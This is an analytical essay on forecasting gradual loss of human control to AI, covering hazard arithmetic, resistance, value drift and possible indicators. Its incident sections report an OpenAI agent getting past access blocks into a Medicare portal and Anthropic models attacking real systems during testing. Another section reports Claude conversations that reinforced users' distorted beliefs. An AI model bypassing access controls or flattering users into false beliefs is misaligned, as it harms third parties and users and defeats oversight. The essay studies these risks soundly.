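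Forecasters have so far underestimated the pace of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, so Martin would have trouble defending 38% for that step. He could still keep his 2% by lowering his estimate for one of the other steps. Those steps concern whether institutions hand over most of their work, whether people correct the problem in time and whether the loss is permanent. Nobody has yet scored a long-range forecast of any of them.

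## Whether small yearly risks add up or are corrected

Ruth and Martin disagree most about whether people would correct a gradual loss of control in time. Even if they agreed that the chance of permanently losing control to AI next year was 1%, they could give very different figures for the century, because the total depends on how the yearly risk changes as people notice the problem and react.

### How yearly risks combine

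If the yearly hazard is h and never changes, humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − h, and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The cumulative risk is therefore

1 − (1 − h)^T.

A constant risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century. Tetlock and colleagues use the same figures in an example about nuclear war and describe two mistaken shortcuts. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, while others average them and conclude that the risk for the whole century is only 1%.

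A yearly risk can change over time. If it starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the total risk over a century is 18% and hardly rises after that, no matter how many centuries follow. If it instead starts at 0.1% and doubles every ten years, the total is lower for the first forty years but ends up far higher.

| Yearly hazard | Risk over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
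| 1%, constant | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.1%, constant | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.1%, doubling every decade | 1% | 27% | Almost 100% |

If the yearly risk is constant, Ruth's estimate of 50% by 2100 implies about 0.9% a year, and Martin's 2% implies about 0.03%. If the risk instead halved every decade, Ruth's estimate would require it to be nearly 3.5% a year already, which is hard to believe when people still run almost everything. Her estimate therefore depends on the yearly risk staying level or rising while people react to it.

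### When nobody knows the hazard

Suppose the hazard is constant but equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% a year. The risk over 50 years is 5% if the hazard is low and 92% if it is high, which averages to 49%. Averaging the hazards first, to 2.55% a year, gives 73%. This is too high because a world that faces 5% a year will probably have its catastrophe within 14 years, and permanent loss of control can happen only once.

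Survival is also evidence of a low hazard. If 50 years pass without a catastrophe, the probability that the hazard is low rises from 50% to about 92.5%, because a world with the high hazard had only an 8% chance of lasting that long. The estimated hazard for the following year falls from 2.55% to about 0.47%, even though nobody has made the world safer.

Martin can fairly use this argument, but each year without a catastrophe is weak evidence for the low hazard. Ten such years would raise its probability only to 62%. The four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT would raise it to 55%, and even that is too high, because for most of that time AI systems were too weak to take over much.

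The argument fails if the danger builds up unseen. Tetlock and colleagues compare long-range forecasters with engineers who assess houses on hillsides. An engineer can't say when a house will slide, but can estimate the risk from the slope, the soil, the foundations and the storms. If water is slowly washing away the soil, a slide is more likely in the eleventh year than in the first, even after ten years without one.

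The same could be true of drift. Suppose that in the dangerous world people spend 30 years handing over their influence without visible trouble, and only then face a hazard of 5% a year. They would learn almost nothing from those 30 years, because both worlds would have looked the same. After 50 quiet years, the probability that the hazard is low would be 73% instead of 92.5%.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the "Flash Crash" as a precedent for gradual loss of control. On 6 May 2010, the leading American share indices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly wiping out almost $1 trillion. The move to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years. Regulators later corrected the problem they had seen by introducing automatic pauses for shares whose prices move too fast, but they did not return trading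 to humans.

### Conflict, mobilisation and reversal

If Jedlička is right that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, they leave out the negative feedback that would reduce the risk. In negative feedback, a process triggers something that opposes it, as when a warm room causes a thermostat to turn off the heating. In his August 2026 paper, he objects that the scenarios treat people as onlookers, although disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance.

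The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also mentions hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data. He expects more such resistance, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

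Resistance could begin before the danger arrives. Depositors who believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, even if its finances are sound. Similarly, people who expect AI to take over might act early enough to change what happens. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a point at which reactions to expected AI become strong enough to redirect its development. It would be a society-wide version of Schubert's self-defeating prediction.

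His other main argument is that countries differ. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States leaves more to companies. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of control that is global and permanent, so one large region that kept its people in charge would prove them wrong. If three regions each had an independent 50% chance of losing control, all three would lose it only 12.5% of the time. But the regions compete, and if the first to hand over its economy and army to AI forced the others to follow, the figure would be closer to 50%.

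Jedlička is right that a forecast has to include the opposition, and that a scenario without any is closer to a warning than a forecast. He is less convincing about what the opposition would achieve. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the looms stayed in use. Jedlička describes the direct impact of such revolts as often short-lived. Workers did win better conditions later, through unions and the vote, but factories and armies still needed them then.

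His own point about lock-in, that early choices about a technology can become very hard to reverse, also weakens his argument. Britain, for example, settled a dispute between rival railway gauges by law in 1846 and still uses the standard it chose. If lock-in applies to AI, society may have only a short period in which resistance can change much.

He also concedes that although societies have often escaped technological traps, this record may reflect survivorship bias and doesn't guarantee that they will escape this one. He notes that some risks become clear only after people depend on their source, as happened with fossil fuels, and that a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades. He allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them. Because he gives no probabilities, his paper supports considering more possible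 futures but doesn't justify any particular discount.

### When resistance weakens with the loss

Negative feedback can limit the total loss without stopping the yearly losses. Suppose people lose two percentage points of their original influence to AI every year, but also regain a tenth of whatever is still lost. The total loss grows until the two amounts balance, at 20%. If they lose three points a year, it levels off at 30%.

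If people need influence to win influence back, losing half of it makes their efforts half as effective, so they then recover only a twentieth of their losses each year.

| | Two points lost each year | Three points lost each year |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery stays at full strength | Loss levels off at 20% | Loss levels off at 30% |
| Recovery weakens as influence falls | Loss levels off at 28% | Complete loss in about a century |

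Nobody can measure influence this neatly, but the example shows how Jedlička and Kulveit could both be partly right. People resist in all four cases. In three they limit the damage, but in the fourth a slightly stronger push overwhelms them. Around the halfway point in the fourth case, people would be losing only half a percentage point a year, and an observer might well conclude that the decline was ending.

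### What people need in order to correct a harm

Ruth's best reply to Jedlička is to agree that people would resist, but to add that they can succeed only if they see the harm, find someone responsible for it, and have enough leverage to make that person stop.

Damage to the ozone layer met all three conditions. Scientists had measured a hole over Antarctica by 1987, when governments signed the treaty restricting the gases responsible. Fairly few companies made the gases, and governments could order them to stop.

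A smaller example comes from the AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page. In August 2025, Australian academics reportedly found made-up references and a false legal quotation in a welfare compliance report that the government had paid the consultancy Deloitte $439,000 to write. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI, corrected the report and returned part of the money. The errors were easier to correct because anyone could look up the references, Deloitte's name was on the cover, and its client could ask for a refund. Reviewers might have found nothing wrong if the AI had subtly skewed the recommendations in a harmful direction and cited only real sources.

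Drift could remove each of these conditions. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) explain how it might remove the first two. They define "trajectory neglect" as underestimating harms that depend on a long history of AI use because vivid disasters and single bad outputs get the attention. Their example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply may be kind, plausible and within the rules, but together the replies make it harder for the person to consider any other explanation.

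They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. No single striking event reveals it. It is hard to attribute, because lonely people may use the assistant more, the assistant may make them lonelier, or both. It is also hard to measure, since researchers have to choose an outcome, a starting point and a period, and an average can hide a group that is doing badly. A ministry that had relied on AI recommendations for ten years would raise the same problems. If its decisions had become harsher, officials could blame the software, the budget or the minister.

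Of the three conditions, Kulveit and colleagues worry most about leverage, because strikes, taxes and votes have worked in societies that needed their people. Ruth's reply is strong, but she hasn't shown that all three conditions will disappear together. People who can see a harm and still have leverage may be able to make someone responsible for it, for example through a law making employers liable for what their AI systems do.

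### Social media as a precedent

Social media is a test of how well people correct a slow, disputed harm while they still have leverage. Li and colleagues use it to suggest what researchers should look for in AI, and stress that it doesn't prove AI will have the same effects.

The cited evidence is mixed. In one study, people were more likely to express moral outrage again if others had approved when they did so before. In another, social media use was linked to better moods in some teenagers and worse moods in others, with little or no link in a third group. Li and colleagues also warn that an obvious remedy, showing people opposing views, doesn't necessarily help, and they cite a study which found that it can increase political polarisation.

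Early studies of chatbots have also had mixed results. Three weeks of talking to a flattering AI affected where people turned for advice and how satisfying they found real company. A four-week trial found no significant effects from the kinds of chatbot use that researchers assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to fare worse, but they may already have been struggling. AI companions can also make people feel less lonely, at least for a while.

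Governments eventually acted on social media without waiting for scientists to agree. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and Australia's ban on accounts for children under 16 took effect in December 2025. Martin can point out that a democracy imposed this ban on some of the world's richest companies, while Ruth can reply that it took 19 years and covers only children. If losing control to AI took about twenty years, a correction that slow would arrive when the loss was nearly complete.

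### Disempowerment in conversations with AI

Researchers have begun to look for drift in how people use AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their collaborators included two of Kulveit's co-authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas. To protect privacy, the team had AI models read the conversations and classify them by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values.

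A severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. In some of these conversations, Claude told users that they were right to think they were under surveillance. In others, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then expressed regret with comments such as "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

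The rise in risky conversations is more worrying than how common they are. Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose over the year, even within the riskiest subjects, and rose most sharply around June 2025. They can't tell whether the AI changed, users became more willing to confide in it, or different people started leaving ratings. Signs of actual harm to users also increased in the summer but fell at the end of the period.

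The ratings suggest that people object to such harm when they notice it, which bears on whether they correct it. Users gave a thumbs-up to the risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. This was true even of users who had adopted a false belief, most of whom never seemed to realise it. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, probably because many of them had expressed regret.

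That matters because companies use people's preferences to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers much. So users' ratings had not clearly led that model to favor such answers, but its scores would do little to reduce them either.

This is good evidence that a person can lose some control without noticing. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, because someone who lets Claude write a break-up message still votes and earns a living. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two could be linked if people working with AI outcompete people working alone and their joint output reflects values that none of them hold. More and more important work would then drift away from what humans want. Nobody has tested this yet. Martin can take some comfort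 that Anthropic's researchers published these findings about their own product within weeks. But they had access to data that outsiders lack, and one week of conversations with one assistant is a small part of AI use.

### How quickly companies found and disclosed incidents

Sudden incidents should be easier to correct than drift because they leave records. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. According to the AI Incident Database, it got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It also wrote files to an internal server. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) uses press reports and OpenAI's account to reconstruct what happened next.

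| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the system | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI discovers the breach | Mid-August | About 60 |
| OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency in charge | 10 September | 84 |
| Services Australia tells the national cyber-security agency | 15 September | 89 |
| Services Australia asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 96 |

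The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays by the government as well. But most of the 96 days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew what its agent had done. The company found out only because a separate incident in July had led it to review earlier activity.

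Anthropic announced a similar problem on 30 July. Some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation. In September, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* described a much larger search, which found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

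Martin could read this as an example of risks being corrected. Both companies searched their records, told the organisations affected and made the incidents public. By November, Information Age was reporting that Australia planned a crackdown on AI in response to the Medicare breach, which is the sort of reaction Jedlička would expect.

But these incidents were relatively easy to detect. Each began on a particular day, left a searchable record, and involved a well-known company. Even so, OpenAI took about two months to notice the breach. A search of 481 million transcripts would not reveal that a ministry's staff had stopped questioning its software, because no single transcript would contain anything wrong.

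Ines would add that people can learn from these incidents only because they recovered from them, and that they could not recover from an existential catastrophe, as Grey and Segerie (2025) note in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. For gradual loss of control, people would have to learn from smaller losses, in single offices or industries, while they could still reverse them.

### Laws that took effect and laws that were postponed

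In July 2026 the European Union moved in both directions with a single law, the Digital Omnibus, which amended its AI Act. The amendment banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to create fake nude pictures of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The European Commission announced in early December that the ban had started to apply.

The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review reported in July that these duties will now begin on 2 December 2027 for some systems, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for others, a delay of 12 months. The duties cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, and include a requirement that people be able to oversee and overrule the system.

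The contrast fits Ruth's account fairly well. The EU acted within months against nudification apps, which have victims who know about the harm, companies that sell them and hardly any public defenders. Any harm from a system that screens benefit claims is spread across thousands of decisions that each look reasonable, and the rules for keeping people in charge of such systems are delayed.

A more innocent explanation is that banning one type of app is simple, whereas companies can't easily comply with rules on high-risk systems until technical standards exist, and those were running late. The EU also delayed the duties rather than repealing them. A single postponement is therefore weak evidence of drift, though a second would be stronger evidence.

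The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports Martin on sudden or shocking harms, because companies and governments did respond to them, if slowly. The little evidence on drift leans towards Ruth, because people often approved of the conversations that put their judgement at risk, and lawmakers delayed the duties meant to keep humans in charge. Two years of mixed results can't support a hazard as high as 1% a year, but they give Martin little reason to assume that the hazard will fall without deliberate effort.

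### Telling a falling hazard from a rising one

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether the yearly risk is rising or falling. If the risk is 0.1% a year now and is equally likely to be halving or doubling every decade, thirty years without a catastrophe would raise the probability that it is halving from 50% to only 51%. Yet the total risk by 2100 would be 2% if the yearly risk is halving and 84% if it is doubling. If Martin gave doubling even a 10% chance, his overall estimate would be about 10%.

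So forecasters need signs that appear earlier. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest comparing what AI systems can do with people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The difference, which they call the capability-control gap, widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Some parts of the gap can be measured, although they admit that neither side of the comparison has an agreed unit and that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin.

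| What to measure | If the hazard is falling | If the hazard is rising |
|---|---|---|
| Time between an AI incident and its discovery | Gets shorter as AI use grows | Gets longer, or outsiders find most incidents |
| Share of planted errors that human reviewers catch | Stays high | Falls year after year |
| Time an office needs to resume its work without AI | Stays short | Grows until nobody attempts it |
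| Tasks that organisations take back from AI after a failure | Common | Rare, even after serious failures |
| Conversations that put users' judgement at risk | Become rarer in random samples from several companies | Become more common |
| Starting dates for human-oversight duties | Hold | Slip again |

This list omits the number of reported incidents because it is hard to interpret. Grey and Segerie counted more than 1,000 entries in the AI Incident Database in 2025, and the Medicare breach of June 2026 is number 1,707. That growth could mean that AI systems behave worse, that more people use them, or that more people report problems.

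Planted errors would be more informative. Some airports already add images of weapons to X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. A benefits office could slip 100 wrong decisions a year into its AI system's recommendations. If reviewers caught 80 in the first year and 30 five years later, they would no longer be overseeing the system effectively, even if complaints had not increased.

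An office could also practise working without AI for a few days each year, to test whether its staff could realistically go back to doing so. If the office needed a day to prepare in 2027 but three months in 2032, Ruth would have a measurement to support her argument. If preparation times stayed short across many offices while AI did more of their work, she ought to lower her estimate.

Li and colleagues propose monitoring AI assistants for repeated agreement without good reason, advice that becomes steadily narrower, and personal details that turn up in unrelated conversations. They also warn that safety must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance. Detecting a slow change in someone's thinking requires a long record of what that person has said. Whoever held such records would gain power over the people in them, so a badly designed effort to detect people's loss of influence could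 reduce their influence further.

The first of the new dates for Europe's oversight duties is less than a year away, and Ruth and Martin could agree now on how much each result should change their estimates. Suppose both thought there was a 70% chance that the duties would begin on time if the hazard was falling, and a 40% chance if it was rising. Someone who started with a 50% estimate that the hazard was falling should then raise it to 64% if the duties began as planned, and lower it to 33% if the EU postponed them again.

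## Whether a change of values would count as a catastrophe

If Ruth and Martin could read an accurate history of the next two centuries, they might agree on every event in it and still disagree about whether it described a catastrophe, because values would probably change so much over that time.

In 1600 English courts hanged people for witchcraft. By 1800 they had stopped, but British ships were still carrying slaves across the Atlantic. Most people in Britain today find both practices appalling. Power has also passed from kings and landowners to elected politicians. At least in recent history, the base rate for large changes in values and in who rules is close to 100% over two centuries.

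That base rate can support a very high or a very low estimate of the risk. Ruth could put the risk above 90%, without knowing anything about AI, if she compared the future with the present and counted any society with very different values as lost. Martin could put AI's contribution near zero if he compared the future with AI to the one people would have had without it, in which values would also have changed. Robin Hanson recommends the second comparison on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*: "To appreciate an AI future, consider a future without AI."

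The phrase "losing control of the future" raises the same difficulty. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, points out that nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery would become common. He thinks no generation really gets to choose the future while competition is strong or societies drift at random. He suggests narrower worries, for example that even the most powerful people will have unusually little influence over their own lives, or that future people will be unusually dissatisfied with their world.

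A commenter answered that humanity could lose the potential to control its future even if it had never used that potential. This seems right, since a prisoner who never wanted to travel has still lost something. But it means Ruth has to argue both that people won't be steering events in 2100 and that they could have steered them if AI hadn't taken over.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson expects people to manage AI much as they manage firms and governments, and he thinks most fear of AI is really fear of the future. Attitudes to family, work, religion and authority have changed enormously, and he sees no fixed human core that would limit further change. He thinks reasoned argument played only a modest part in these changes. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he expects values to change faster than before even without AI, partly through technologies such as genetic engineering.

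Hanson also thinks AI systems will resemble us more than people fear. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he uses "genes" for whatever shapes the behaviour of people and their descendants, and argues that most human "genes" have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Companies want AI systems to fit into human society, so they give them tendencies towards traits such as friendship, humour and respect for law. Those systems will help build their successors and pass the tendencies on. He concludes that AIs are "literally our descendants", and that fighting them because they seem strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

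Hanson thinks that taking humanity's side against minds it has not yet produced is as odd as banning space travel because settlers would one day outnumber the people who stayed on Earth and might even attack them. Those settlers do not exist yet, and they would be the descendants of people now on Earth.

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, used this argument against a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict that superhuman AI would kill everyone. As he summarises it, they argue that you can learn little from a mind's training about what it will want later, just as it would have been hard to predict from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or contraception. Hanson objects that, by this reasoning, we would have to condemn any descendants who changed, including human ones. He also doubts that people can influence AI only early on, because they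 might spend a long time rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest.

Hanson does not assume that people today will like the result. In *AI is Acceleration*, he writes that descendants have always changed their values, often against their ancestors' wishes, and have eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with them. Preventing this, he says, would require "unprecedented powers over descendants". In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson told the AI researcher Katja Grace that he instead feared a civilisation so determined to keep its values that it might never dare to settle other stars and would slowly decay at home.

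That is a good reason not to freeze human values forever, but a weak reason not to delay changes to them. Hanson compares futures that last a billion years or more, and a century's delay would take up at most a ten-millionth of that time. When Grace suggested delaying change to gain more control over future values, he replied that a delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run.

Hanson has since become gloomier about the future without AI. He now fears that human culture outside work is changing in ways that make societies less able to sustain themselves, and *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes the darker tone of his writing. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that competition under capitalism will keep AI cultures "adaptive", as long as people don't coddle AI systems or tie them to present human culture. A reader asked why anyone would want this, since the obvious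 adaptation would be to cut humans out.

If Hanson is right, a future without AI would also be risky, so AI accounts for a smaller share of the risk. But his standard for a good culture is partly that it can survive and spread. Ruth doesn't have to accept that standard, because a culture could meet it while making most of its members miserable.

### Speed and resemblance

Critics often reply that AI would change values much faster. Hanson answers that human culture can change quickly too, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter. He would rather measure change against the number of events the most important creatures live through.

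Clock time matters to the people living through a change of values. In Lantz's account, Hanson says the economy now doubles roughly every 15 years. If values changed by the same amount with each doubling, ten doublings' worth of change would take 150 years at today's pace, long enough for about six generations to grow up, each with the values of its time. If an AI economy doubled every month, as Hanson has suggested it might, the same change would take ten months, and people would have to live under values they weren't raised to hold.

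Hanson told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that he didn't expect change to go faster than "we" could adapt. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said whoever dominated the economy. If AI systems dominated it, change could go faster than humans could adapt. Hanson's reassurance therefore applies only to whoever dominates the economy, and Ruth expects humans to lose that position.

AI may also have less in common with us than distant human descendants would. Garfinkel agrees with Hanson that drift in values is not specific to AI, but he thinks human biology strongly favours certain values, and AI need not have the same biases. A child in almost any society gets hungry, feels pain and forms attachments to other people. Hanson thinks humans are far more pliable than that. He told Grace that ChatGPT cared about *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* because people had made it care, and she replied that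 it could briefly pretend to care about them.

A comment on Hanson's 2025 post quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI systems to dogs. Breeders made most dogs friendly by choosing which ones could reproduce, and people choose which AI models to develop and release. The comparison supports Hanson as long as people do the choosing. But Hanson expects humans to have less influence on how AI values drift after AI dominates the economy, and that is the stage Ruth worries about most.

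Her best reply may be that past changes in values were easier to live with because the people who grew up after them mostly shared the new values. If the values that mattered belonged to AI systems, people might keep roughly their present values and be unable to act on them. Garfinkel makes a related point about *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep people in a simulated world. He says its characters may have no less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had, but they have far less control over their own lives.

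### Carlsmith and the ancient Greeks

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines Hanson's criticism in an essay from his series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". He reconstructs it in three steps:

1. People fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
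2. Neither belief is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group, which Hanson calls "othering" the AIs.

Carlsmith thinks the debate should focus on the second step. Hanson defends it by claiming that AIs will be more like us than people expect, and that future humans will be less like us. Carlsmith thinks the first claim needs more argument. Companies can train a system to fit into the human economy without giving it human values, much as an actor can play a devoted butler without being devoted. Hanson also expects law and competition to keep the peace, but Carlsmith thinks he assumes too much about how well laws would protect humans if AIs held most of the hard power.

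One reader thought Carlsmith had missed the part of Hanson's case that says AIs need not unite against us. Clever people could in theory gang up on everyone else, but they don't think of themselves as one side. This is a fair objection to many stories of a sudden takeover, but it matters less for gradual loss of control, which doesn't require AIs to unite.

Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously. He suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the modern world. But if Hanson is right, and human values would drift even without AI until the future was worthless by our standards, Carlsmith argues that anyone who cares about the future has a reason to control it more. An equally bad future without AI would not make a bad future with AI more acceptable.

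Hanson asks whether we are glad that the Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't create somebody else. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad of that. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, after careful reflection, would be glad that they hadn't controlled our values. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, he would have been mistaken, by his own standards, to stop later generations from abolishing it.

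Hanson can't easily give that answer, because he thinks reason had little to do with the changes. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should copy their restraint. If so, we should expect to be horrified by our own descendants, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

It is hard to know what the ancient Greeks would have thought of the modern world. Lantz reports that Mowshowitz expected most ancient people to recover from the shock and approve of much of what they saw, including the end of slavery. Hanson listed things they might not forgive, such as neglecting their gods, talking back to elders and caring more about romance than family. Mowshowitz replied that some of the old values had been practical, and that someone who worshipped Apollo for a good harvest might stop once he had fertiliser. He added that he would be mostly fine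 with a galaxy full of people with the values of China in 2000 BC.

Carlsmith still feels uneasy about shaping the values of people who don't exist yet, and thinks anyone working on AI alignment should too. He distinguishes this from brainwashing, because choosing which of two possible people will exist does not change the mind of either. It is also possible to leave room for later moral progress while trying to avoid the worst futures.

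Hanson's argument is stronger as a complaint about inconsistency than as a reason to worry less about AI. Someone convinced that value drift in AI and in humans is equally bad could stop worrying about AI, but could also start worrying about human drift as well.

### One forecast and several risks

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that values will change greatly by 2200 with advanced AI, and a 60% chance without it. She reports a risk of 80% if she counts all large change, or 20 percentage points if she counts only what AI adds. To count only change that people today would condemn on reflection, she must also judge how much of the change they would condemn.

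| What she counts | With AI | Without AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large change | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Condemned change, if that is half of all change with AI and a quarter without it | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| Condemned change, if that is a quarter either way | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

The second row is closer to Ruth's view, because it assumes that AI would lead to worse values as well as more change. In that row, AI adds more to condemned change than to change overall. This is possible because values would often have changed anyway, and AI could replace a change people would accept with one they would reject. The third row is closer to Hanson's view. What AI adds differs by a factor of five between the two rows, even though the 80% and the 60% stay the same.

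The 20 points are also a net figure: the share of cases in which AI would cause a large change that would not otherwise have happened, minus the share in which it would prevent one. If AI never prevented such a change, the first share would be 20%. But AI might keep values stable in up to 20% of cases, for instance by helping a government enforce its preferred morality, and the first share would then be as high as 40%.

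The date also matters. If large changes arrived at a constant rate without AI, a 60% chance by 2200 would become 80% by about 2330, and more than 99% within a thousand years. On that assumption, AI would mostly bring forward a change that would have happened anyway, as Hanson argues. Someone who cares about the next few generations might still think a 130-year delay very valuable.

None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe in the sense of mass death or a permanent loss of control. Values could change completely while people kept the power to change them again. People could also lose that power without any change in values, if AI systems permanently enforced the morality of 2026.

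### Whether losing power is bad in itself

When Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on the EA Forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether gradual and peaceful disempowerment might be a good thing. Like Duvenaud, he used the example of the aristocracy, but he drew the opposite lesson, that hardly anyone now regrets the English aristocrats' loss of dominance because everybody else gained and many aristocrats still lived well. Barnett thinks an impartial observer could welcome a flourishing AI civilisation in which humans had little power, if the AI systems have experiences and aims that deserve moral weight. He compares such systems to children, who grow up and pursue their own goals.

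Barnett had earlier criticised the five-premise argument in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* for not distinguishing a comfortable loss of influence from a ruinous one. He thinks a future in which humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well is acceptable and more or less the default. The paper's author replied that he mainly meant perpetual oppression or extinction, and that both kinds of outcome were significant but differed ethically in important ways.

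A small share could be comfortable. If the economy grew a thousandfold, 1% of it would be ten times the world's income today. Barnett expects people to live off property and investments. Critics doubted that the law would keep protecting these assets, and Duvenaud doubts it too. Someone could share that doubt and still agree with Barnett that such a future would be good if it lasted.

Hanson's view also depends on AI systems having experiences. In a conversation with him, Grace said that a world where nothing happened except a number growing in a ledger would lack what she cared about. Hanson thought that companies could cheaply give AI systems experiences if customers wanted them, but he admits elsewhere that there is almost no data on which physical systems are conscious. If people handed their civilisation to minds that turned out to feel nothing, there might be nobody left with the power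 to correct the mistake.

This is one reason to treat an irreversible loss as a loss even if the result looks good. Another is that the people who lose control may not have consented. Suppose one couple gives their farm to their grown-up children, and another couple discovers that they have signed theirs away over twenty years, in forms that never mentioned ownership. The children might run both farms equally well, but the second couple has a grievance, and it is worse if no court can return the farm. Barnett condemns violent disempowerment but accepts the peaceful or voluntary kind. Kulveit's scenario could be peaceful without being voluntary, because competition would push people into each step and nobody would ask them whether they agreed to the overall change.

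Some people would openly choose to hand control to AI. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values shift as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Choosing the handover would answer the objection about consent, at least for the generation that agreed to it, but the handover might still be impossible to reverse.

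Keeping control of digital minds could also wrong them. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, Hanson argues that binding such minds to the dominant human culture looks a lot like slavery. If they can suffer, people who insist on permanent control over them need a better justification than habit. But this argument is about how to treat minds that exist, and it doesn't imply that anyone must create them quickly or create so many that humans lose their influence.

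Ruth's number, like Duvenaud's, depends on the answer. Her 50% includes 46 points for futures in which people survive. If half of those points were for futures in which people lived comfortably beside flourishing AI minds, Barnett might subtract those 23 points and count 27%. Ruth can keep all 50 points as an estimate of permanent loss of control, because people lose control in every future the estimate covers. Before she tells someone how likely a bad future is, she should find out whether they agree with Barnett.
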